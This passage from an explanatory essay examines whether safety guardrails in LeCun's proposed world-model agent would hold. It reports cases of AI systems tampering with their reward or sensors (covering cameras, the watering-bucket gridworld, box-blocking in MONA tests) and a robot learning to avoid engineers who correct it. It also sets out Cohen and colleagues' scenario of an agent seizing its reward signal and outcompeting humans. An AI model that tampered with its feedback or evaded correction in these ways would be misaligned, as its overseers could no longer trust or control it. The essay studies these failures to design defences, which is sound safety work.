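2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them.
3. It has no strong built-in preference for the goal its designers intended over the one that concerns the physical signal.
4. An experiment to tell the two apart costs little under either hypothesis.
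5. If no conceivable theoretical argument rules something out, an agent with enough possible actions can probably do it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in a contest that it is possible to win.

An example with invented numbers shows why the second and fourth assumptions matter. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per step, the agent plans for 1,000 steps, and it gives the camera hypothesis only a 10% chance. Making the card lowers the total by 0.1. If the camera hypothesis is right, the card brings an extra 0.4 per step, or 400 in all. The expected gain is 40, so the agent makes the card.

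Cohen and colleagues conclude that such an agent would then protect its control of the signal. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, they expect it to outcompete people for resources such as energy, leaving none for growing food. The Decoder, in an article about their paper, states that humanity would likely not survive the deployment of a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind.

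Each assumption can fail. An agent that planned only one step ahead would not make the card, because it would expect to gain only 0.04, less than the cost of making it. A cautious agent might never try to tamper with the camera, and some agents would have no way to reach it. The third assumption is perhaps the easiest to dispute, because nobody knows which hypothesis a trained network would learn more readily. Turner would add that a trained policy need not seek the signal at all. Cohen and colleagues discuss several possible ways to avoid the problem, including short planning horizons, imitation of people and aversion to risk, but have concerns about each.

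Their argument does not apply directly to LeCun's intrinsic cost, because a formula defines what that cost measures and the agent does not have to guess. But LeCun's critic learns from recorded costs, which the agent computes from what it perceived. For the critic, the hypothesis that cost follows perception is therefore always correct. If its training data included times when the camera was turned away, the critic could learn to favor turning it away, even if the designer meant the formula to describe the room.

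### What immutability protects

The agent cannot tamper with an immutable intrinsic cost function, but real hardware may not guarantee immutability. A bug in some versions of Super Mario lets players run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, and Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolation or encryption to hold indefinitely against more capable agents.

LeCun's planner would help even if the lock failed, since it scores predicted states with its current formula. It also plans as if it will carry out the whole sequence itself, so it resembles the agent in the grid that accepted the correction. The critic makes it less clear that the robot would accept correction too, because the critic learns from what happened after each state, including any changes engineers made. Suppose engineers tightened the guardrail at every service visit, and the robot recorded higher costs afterwards.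 The critic could learn to predict a high cost for letting an engineer in, and the robot might start avoiding engineers.

Making the cost formula immutable doesn't protect its input. One natural deterrent to tampering is that the robot uses the same camera to see the room and to calculate its cost. While the camera faces the wall, the robot can't see the table it has to clear. If the guardrail had a separate camera, the robot could cover that one and still see the table. Engineers who give the guardrail its own frozen encoder should therefore connect it to the sensors the robot uses for its task, or put the guardrail's sensors out of the robot's reach.

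A guardrail could also use the history of observations. Once the robot has seen the child reach for the pan, the cost of 10 would remain until a later picture showed her safe. Turning the camera away would then have a cost of 11, so the robot would move the pan. But the robot would have to keep checking on people it had lost sight of, and a misleading picture could still clear the cost.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggests penalizing an agent for planning to tamper, before it carries out the plan. This suits LeCun's agent, which calculates a cost for every state it imagines. If a plan to point the camera away from a child near a hazard carried a penalty of 6, the total cost of turning the camera would rise from 1 to 7. But the designer would have to anticipate each trick. The robot could still avoid seeing the burn, without turning the camera, by waiting in the hall until the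 danger had passed.

### When perception learns from the cost

LeCun lets the cost's gradient train the encoder as well as guide the planner, so the robot could also come to see less danger without choosing any action to that end.

An encoder with a single weight, w, can illustrate the process. Let x = 2 be the closeness of the robot's arm to a child. The encoder outputs z = w × x, and the guardrail cost is max(0, z − 1). While the cost is above zero, its gradient with respect to w is x, so each training step with a step size of 0.1 lowers w by 0.2.

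| Training steps | w | Encoded closeness, z | Guardrail cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |

The arm has not moved, and the formula has not changed.

LeCun's other training criteria would resist this shrinking. The encoder also has to keep as much information as possible, and VICReg, one method he describes, penalizes any number that varies too little between scenes. But the encoder could instead lower every output by 1. The arm near the child would then be encoded as 1, and the guardrail cost would be 0. The numbers would vary as much as before and contain the same information, and the world model could shift its predictions by the same amount without losing accuracy. Since nothing in VICReg opposes the shift, even a weak gradient from the cost could eventually produce it. SIGReg would resist a shift because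 it pushes the numbers towards an average of zero, but it would still allow a rotation.

Engineers can prevent this by stopping the cost's gradient before it reaches the encoder's parameters. Common machine-learning software has an operation that does this by treating the latent state as a constant during that part of the calculation. The encoder then learns only from prediction. The planner can still use the gradient to improve actions, because doing so doesn't change any module's parameters.

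The world model needs the same protection. If it were trained to lower the cost, it could learn to predict that a pan on the edge of the table will stay there. The critic's training also needs care, because the critic's error depends on both its forecast and the later intrinsic cost. If this error could change the encoder through the intrinsic cost, the encoder could make the forecast easy by encoding every scene so that its intrinsic cost is 0. Training the encoder through the forecast is less dangerous, because that trains it to keep features that help to forecast harm.

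Stopping gradients does not remove every pressure towards seeing less cost. If engineers trained ten encoders and kept the one whose robot recorded the lowest average cost, they might choose the one that overlooked the most hazards. To avoid this, they would have to compare the encoders on scenes where they already knew the correct cost. Stopping gradients also does not prevent the robot from turning its camera away from hazards.

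### Experiments with tampering

The best-known early test is in AI Safety Gridworlds, which Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2017. An agent has to water tomatoes that dry out at random, and it earns reward for every tomato that appears watered. While the agent stands on one particular square, a bucket covers its head and all the tomatoes look watered. A hidden score counts only the tomatoes that really are watered. The researchers trained two standard agents, A2C and Rainbow, and both learned to collect high reward while doing poorly on the hidden score.

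In REALab, a three-dimensional simulator that Ramana Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, the positions of blocks encode the agent's feedback, so the agent can change its feedback by pushing the blocks. In a companion paper, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues found that standard learning methods led agents to tamper with the blocks, while a method called decoupled approval kept them on the task.

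Decoupled approval asks the supervisor about one action while the agent carries out a second, independently chosen action. Suppose the supervisor would give work a score of 1 and tampering a score of 0, but tampering adds 5 to whatever score the agent receives next. In ordinary training, working earns 1 and tampering earns 5, so the agent learns to tamper. With decoupling, the extra 5 goes to whichever action the supervisor was asked about. If the agent chooses both actions at random, work receives an average score of 3.5 and tampering 2.5. Work still scores 1 more than tampering, as it would with feedback that had not been tampered with. The method fails if tampering can raise the score of one particular action, for example by making the supervisor approve only of tampering.

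In 2025, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a training method called MONA. In one test, an agent moves around a grid and pushes boxes into a hole. The designers want only one box in the hole, and a camera is supposed to stop the agent once it is there. An agent trained to maximize reward over the whole episode learns to block the camera with a box and then push in more. MONA instead trains each action on its immediate reward and a supervisor's approval of where the action leads, and the agent trained this way did the intended task. The method protects only against plans that the supervisor would recognize as bad or would have no reason to approve.

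These experiments show that tampering can emerge from ordinary training when the environment makes it easy, but not how often it would emerge elsewhere, since the researchers built a trick into each environment. They are also weak evidence about LeCun's agent, because none of them combines a learned world model with a fixed cost on latent states. The gridworld agents had to find the bucket by chance before they could learn to use it. A planner might foresee the effect of a bucket it had never touched, but only if its world model predicted that effect, and it would benefit only if its cost depended on the picture.

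Researchers could test this in a small experiment by giving a JEPA planner a camera it can turn and a hazard with a fixed cost of 10. As in the kitchen example, removing the hazard would take an effort of 5 and looking away an effort of 1. They would compare an encoder that sees one picture at a time with one that remembers earlier pictures, and train each with and without the cost's gradient. If only the planners without memory looked away, the remedy would be a better model of the room. If planners with memory also looked away after training with the gradient, that training would have made them forget the hazard.

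## Whether guardrails still bind when learned parts weigh or bypass them

Even if the household robot perceives the room correctly and its guardrail formula scores every state as the designer intended, the guardrail may not constrain what the robot does. In LeCun's design, the configurator can give the score a low weight, a large gain elsewhere can outweigh it, or the robot can act without calculating it in advance. None of these requires a change to the guardrail's code.

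### The weight of a guardrail

Suppose a plan would clear the table sooner, a gain of 8 on the task, but the robot's arm would bump into a resident. The guardrail formula scores the bump at 5. With a weight of 2, the guardrail adds 10 to the plan's cost, which is more than the gain of 8, so the robot rejects the plan. With a weight of 1, the guardrail adds only 5, and the robot accepts the plan. The formula gives 5 both times, but the robot rejects the plan when the weight is above 1.6 and accepts it when the weight is below 1.6.

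In the 2022 paper, the configurator sets these weights. LeCun calls the intrinsic cost immutable, but only each term's formula can be immutable, because the weighted sum changes with the weights. He suggests that the configurator should adjust the intrinsic terms only through their weights, although it could change the critic in more complex ways. He says more complex changes to the intrinsic cost could make the agent's basic drives hard to control, "including cost terms that implement safety guardrails". But he gives no minimum weight, and a guardrail with a weight of 0 has no effect.

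The paper doesn't describe how to train the configurator, and the guardrail's weight depends heavily on the training signal. Suppose the robot clears 70 of 100 tables when the weight is 2, and 90 when it is 1. If engineers rewarded the configurator for cleared tables, it would learn to choose 1. Training it to lower the total cost would also push the weight down, which is the kind of drift LeCun wants to prevent.

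Engineers could instead judge every plan with a weight of 2, whatever weight the configurator had chosen. Bumping into the resident would then count as a net loss of 2, and the configurator would learn to keep the weight above 1.6. But it could learn this only if somebody was near the table on some evenings during training, because otherwise both weights would get the same score.

The configurator can also weaken a guardrail without changing its weight, because it adjusts the perception module to extract what the current task needs. If it tuned perception so closely to plates that the encoder no longer detected the resident, the guardrail cost would fall from 5 to 0.

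### Penalties and constraints

Fixing the guardrail's weight at 2 does not solve the problem if the configurator can still change the other weights. If it raised the task's weight from 1 to 1.5, the gain of 8 would count as 12 and outweigh the guardrail's 10. An error in the critic could have the same effect. If it underestimated the plan's later costs by 3, the gain of 8 would appear to be 11.

A hard constraint avoids this comparison, so a plan with a guardrail cost of 5 fails whether it gains 8 or 8,000 on the task.

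LeCun's later talks don't settle whether guardrails are constraints or costs. In the slides for his 2026 Brown lecture, he writes that guardrail objectives "implement safety constraints", but a diagram of the planner labels them "Guardrail Costs", and he gives no method for enforcing them.

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually write safety limits as a constrained Markov decision process. The agent receives rewards and costs separately, and it has to

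maximize J_R subject to J_C ≤ b

where J_R is its average total reward, J_C is its average total cost, and b is the limit. Many methods solve this by turning it back into a sum:

J_R − λ × (J_C − b)

The Lagrange multiplier, λ, sets how heavily cost counts against reward. Training raises λ while the agent exceeds the cost limit and can lower it afterwards. Suppose the limit is 2, λ starts at 1, and each unit of cost above the limit raises λ by 0.1. An agent that repeatedly gains a reward of 8 at a cost of 5 exceeds the limit by 3 each time, so λ rises to 1.3, 1.6 and then 1.9. The cost of 5 now counts as 9.5, which outweighs the reward, so the agent gives up the plan.

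A multiplier λ is therefore a weight, like the ones the configurator sets, but a fixed rule raises it whenever the agent breaks the limit. The drawback is that the weight rises only after the agent has broken the limit. Also, if training ends before the robot moves to a new home, λ will stay at the value that suited the old one.

The limit also applies only to the average cost per episode. An agent with a limit of 2 can satisfy it by incurring no cost in nine episodes and a cost of 20 in the tenth. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) write in *RECREG* that this approach is often inappropriate where safety is critical.

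A planner can be stricter and apply the limit to every plan it considers, but it can check only the states it predicts. If the world model predicts that a child will stay by the door and she runs to the table instead, a plan with a predicted guardrail cost of 0 may have a real cost of 5. Goodall and Belardinelli calculate how accurate a learned model must be for such a check to be reliable. If the acceptable risk is ε and the check covers H steps, the model's probabilities for the next state may be off by at most ε/H. An acceptable risk of 1% over 20 steps therefore allows an error of 0.05 percentage points per step.

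They also calculate how much experience is enough to reach this accuracy in a small environment whose states can all be listed. Halving the acceptable risk quadruples that amount. The agent needs this experience of every action in every state, including harmful actions that nobody would allow in a home.

### What agents with cost limits achieve

The most common test is Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move to targets, push boxes or press buttons. According to *SB-TRPO* (2025), the robots incur costs for touching or displacing hazards, leaving safe regions and exceeding speed limits. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the benchmark's own limit is an average cost of 25 per episode. That limit would be far too lenient for a guardrail against hurting people.

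Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, aimed for almost no cost at all. They cite LeCun's 2022 paper as a forerunner, and their agent adds a learned cost model and a cost critic to DreamerV3. One version plans as follows:

1. It simulates about 500 plans, each 15 steps long.
2. It estimates the cost of each plan over a whole episode.
3. If enough plans are below the limit, it ranks those by reward.
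4. If too few are, it ranks all the plans by cost and favours the lowest.
5. It generates new plans similar to the best ones and repeats the process, six rounds in all.

The fourth step means the limit is not absolute. When every plan looks dangerous, the agent carries out one that looks less dangerous than the others.

For tasks with camera input, Huang and colleagues set the limit at 2. Their learned cost model gives a small positive cost even to completely safe states, so the planner might have rejected everything with a limit of 0. For tasks with numerical sensor readings, they calculated the cost from reconstructed readings and could set the limit at 0. This somewhat supports LeCun's preference for fixed formulas, at least where the agent can recover the quantities the formula needs.

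In five camera-based tasks, another version of SafeDreamer earned about as much reward as an earlier safe agent with a world model and incurred 94.3% less cost. The table compares this version with DreamerV3, which had no safety limit, in two racing simulators. In the first, the car incurred a cost of 1 for each step in which a wheel skidded. In the second, it had to avoid barriers and fences.

| Simulator | DreamerV3: reward | DreamerV3: cost | SafeDreamer: reward | SafeDreamer: cost |
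|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Racing | 775 | 580 | 763 | 0.04 |
| FormulaOne | 32.2 | 56.4 | 25.3 | 0.43 |

These are large reductions, and in Car-Racing they cost the agent almost no reward.

The experiments also show why a guardrail may need a critic. Huang and colleagues tested a planner that used the simulator itself as its world model but had no cost critic. It had trouble staying safe among moving obstacles because it planned only 15 steps ahead.

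But a guardrail that relies on a learned cost critic is subject to the critic's errors. Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, gave their agent, SPOWL, several cost critics. When they trained these critics on the lowest of their estimates, the agent committed dangerous violations. Using the highest estimate overestimated the costs and worsened the agent's performance, so they used the average.

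The right limit was also hard to find. When Latyshev and colleagues included the critic's forecast in each plan's cost, a low limit kept the agent from exploring, so it learned almost nothing, while higher limits led to steeply rising violations. Without the forecast, only very small limits kept the agent safe, because small costs add up over many plans. They calculate that a limit of 1 per three-step plan could allow about 70 violations in a 200-step episode. SPOWL therefore adjusts its limit continually, accepting only plans that look at least as safe as the actions its trained policy would take.

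Training an agent with a stricter cost limit does not ensure that it causes less harm. Latyshev and colleagues trained PPO-Lag, a version of PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, to press buttons among moving obstacles. Its average cost was 43.7 with a limit of 2 and 33.6 with a limit of 25, although the results varied widely between runs. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that most of the algorithms it compared struggled to find a consistently safe policy because training oscillated near the limit.

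### When the policy acts alone

Once the household robot has cleared many tables, it can do the job in Mode-1, where its policy chooses actions without the world model or the cost. The cost module still scores the present state and stores the result, so a guardrail would register a collision only after the collision had begun.

The policy can inherit some caution from the plans it copies. If the planner always steered around people, the policy may learn to do the same. But its training error measures how far its action is from the planner's, not how much harm the difference could do. If the planner steers 20 centimetres to the left to avoid a child and the policy goes straight on, the error is the same as if the obstacle had been a chair. As with the critic, a low average error can therefore hide a rare but dangerous mistake.

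A policy that acts alone can be safe. In both racing simulators, SafeDreamer acted through its policy without planning. That policy had trained directly on the predicted costs rather than by copying a planner, so a dangerous action counted for more than a harmless one. LeCun's policy could train in the same way.

Such training still cannot prepare the policy for conditions it never included. In a third driving simulator, SafeDreamer reached its destination in all 10 tests with an average cost of 2.2, but Huang and colleagues trained and tested it on the same road and varied only the positions of the vehicles. A policy may keep its skills in a new place but use them to pursue the wrong goal, as the CoinRun agents did when they ran past the coin.

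Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, studied this problem in a simulator of diabetes treatment. They compared eight safe reinforcement-learning algorithms across three types of diabetes and three age groups. Policies that had satisfied their safety limits in training frequently violated the same limits with new patients, whose bodies responded differently.

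### Checking each action before the robot carries it out

Kwon and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by adding a shield, which, like a latent safety filter, uses a learned model to block unsafe actions. For two of the strongest algorithms, the shield increased the time patients' blood sugar stayed in the target range by 13–14%. This is encouraging evidence that a learned check can still help under distribution shift.

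RECREG's shield shows how such a check could work in LeCun's agent:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The world model simulates that action, followed by the actions of a separate backup policy that the agent has trained only to stay safe.
3. The shield estimates how likely a violation is in these simulated futures.
4. If the risk is below a limit, the robot carries out the proposed action. Otherwise, it follows the backup policy.

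Simulating the backup policy as well lets the shield reject an action that seems harmless at first but leaves no safe way to continue.

Goodall and Belardinelli prove that this method keeps the total risk below a chosen level whatever the proposing policy has learned. The proof assumes that the backup policy is safe enough from the starting states and that the shield estimates the risk correctly. The proof also divides the total risk among all the actions. If the robot may take a total risk of 1% over 1,000 actions, equal division allows 0.001% per action. Goodall and Belardinelli found equal division too cautious in practice and instead deduct only each action's immediate risk.

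The shield met the required probability of safety in three of four small environments whose exact rules it knew. In the fourth it reached 95.1% instead of 96%, a gap within the margin of error. A version built on DreamerV3 had few violations in the submarine game Seaquest and earned more reward than the methods the researchers compared it with. But for this version, the guarantee holds only if the learned model is accurate enough.

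*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) addresses changes that the agent cannot observe directly, such as a floor becoming more slippery. Its shield infers the hidden properties from recent experience and blocks actions when its predictions are too uncertain. In tests, all run in simulation, the shield consistently reduced safety violations in unfamiliar versions of the tasks. According to the paper, the method needs suitable data in advance, and its guarantees rely on assumptions about the cost function.

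LeCun's design already contains some of what a shield needs. In Mode-1, the agent can optionally predict the next state and its cost to correct the world model afterwards. Engineers could make this prediction compulsory, extend it further ahead and use it to check each action before the robot moves. Like the latent safety filters, however, the shield could evaluate only what the encoder captured.

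### What the safeguards cost

LeCun's supporters can therefore reply that all of these failures are avoidable. Designers can take the guardrails out of the configurator's control, turn them into constraints, and hardwire a final check between every policy and the motors. The proposal would be stronger if it required these changes, but each makes the agent less flexible or slower.

A guardrail with a fixed weight or limit has to suit every task. A strict rule against contact is right when the robot carries a knife, but it would stop the robot from helping a resident out of a chair. In LeCun's design, the configurator can adjust weights so that one agent can do different jobs. If it can't adjust them, the designer has to write the difference between harmful and helpful contact into the formula.

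The final check also takes time, and Mode-1 is meant to save time. To choose one action, SafeDreamer's planner predicts about 45,000 steps (six rounds of 500 plans, each 15 steps long). Checking one proposed action in 100 simulated futures of the same length would take 1,500 predicted steps, so a check needs much less computation than a search. But LeCun's agent can run several policies at once and has only one world model. If every action needed a prediction, the policies would have to wait for one another, or the agent would need a separate model for the check.

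Latyshev and colleagues' results roughly show how much performance an agent may lose when it keeps costs low. The table compares three agents in Safety Gymnasium. TD-MPC2 had no safety limit. Each entry gives the average reward, then the average cost.

| Task | TD-MPC2 | SafeDreamer | SPOWL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching targets, few hazards | 27.5 / 52.3 | 12.0 / 10.3 | 26.9 / 1.5 |
| Reaching targets, more hazards | 27.4 / 179.0 | 5.2 / 0 | 13.7 / 4.8 |
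| Pressing buttons among moving obstacles | 33.4 / 103.3 | 0.1 / 0.3 | 10.0 / 5.4 |
| Reaching targets with a car | 34.8 / 51.2 | 6.6 / 0 | 31.3 / 1.0 |

SPOWL kept 98% of TD-MPC2's reward in the easiest task but only 30% among moving obstacles, and it still had some violations in every task. SafeDreamer often had few violations but earned very little reward. It may perform better than these results suggest, since the developers of a rival method ran the tests and Huang and colleagues had reported better results. Even so, SPOWL's pattern is plausible for a household robot, which would lose little performance to safety in an empty kitchen and much more when children were running around.

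SPOWL also committed violations early in training, before it had learned to avoid them. A shield can prevent such violations from the start if someone supplies an accurate model and a safe backup action. A robot clearing a table could stop as its backup, but one helping a resident down the stairs cannot safely stop or let go, so it needs a more skilful backup policy, which it would probably have to learn.
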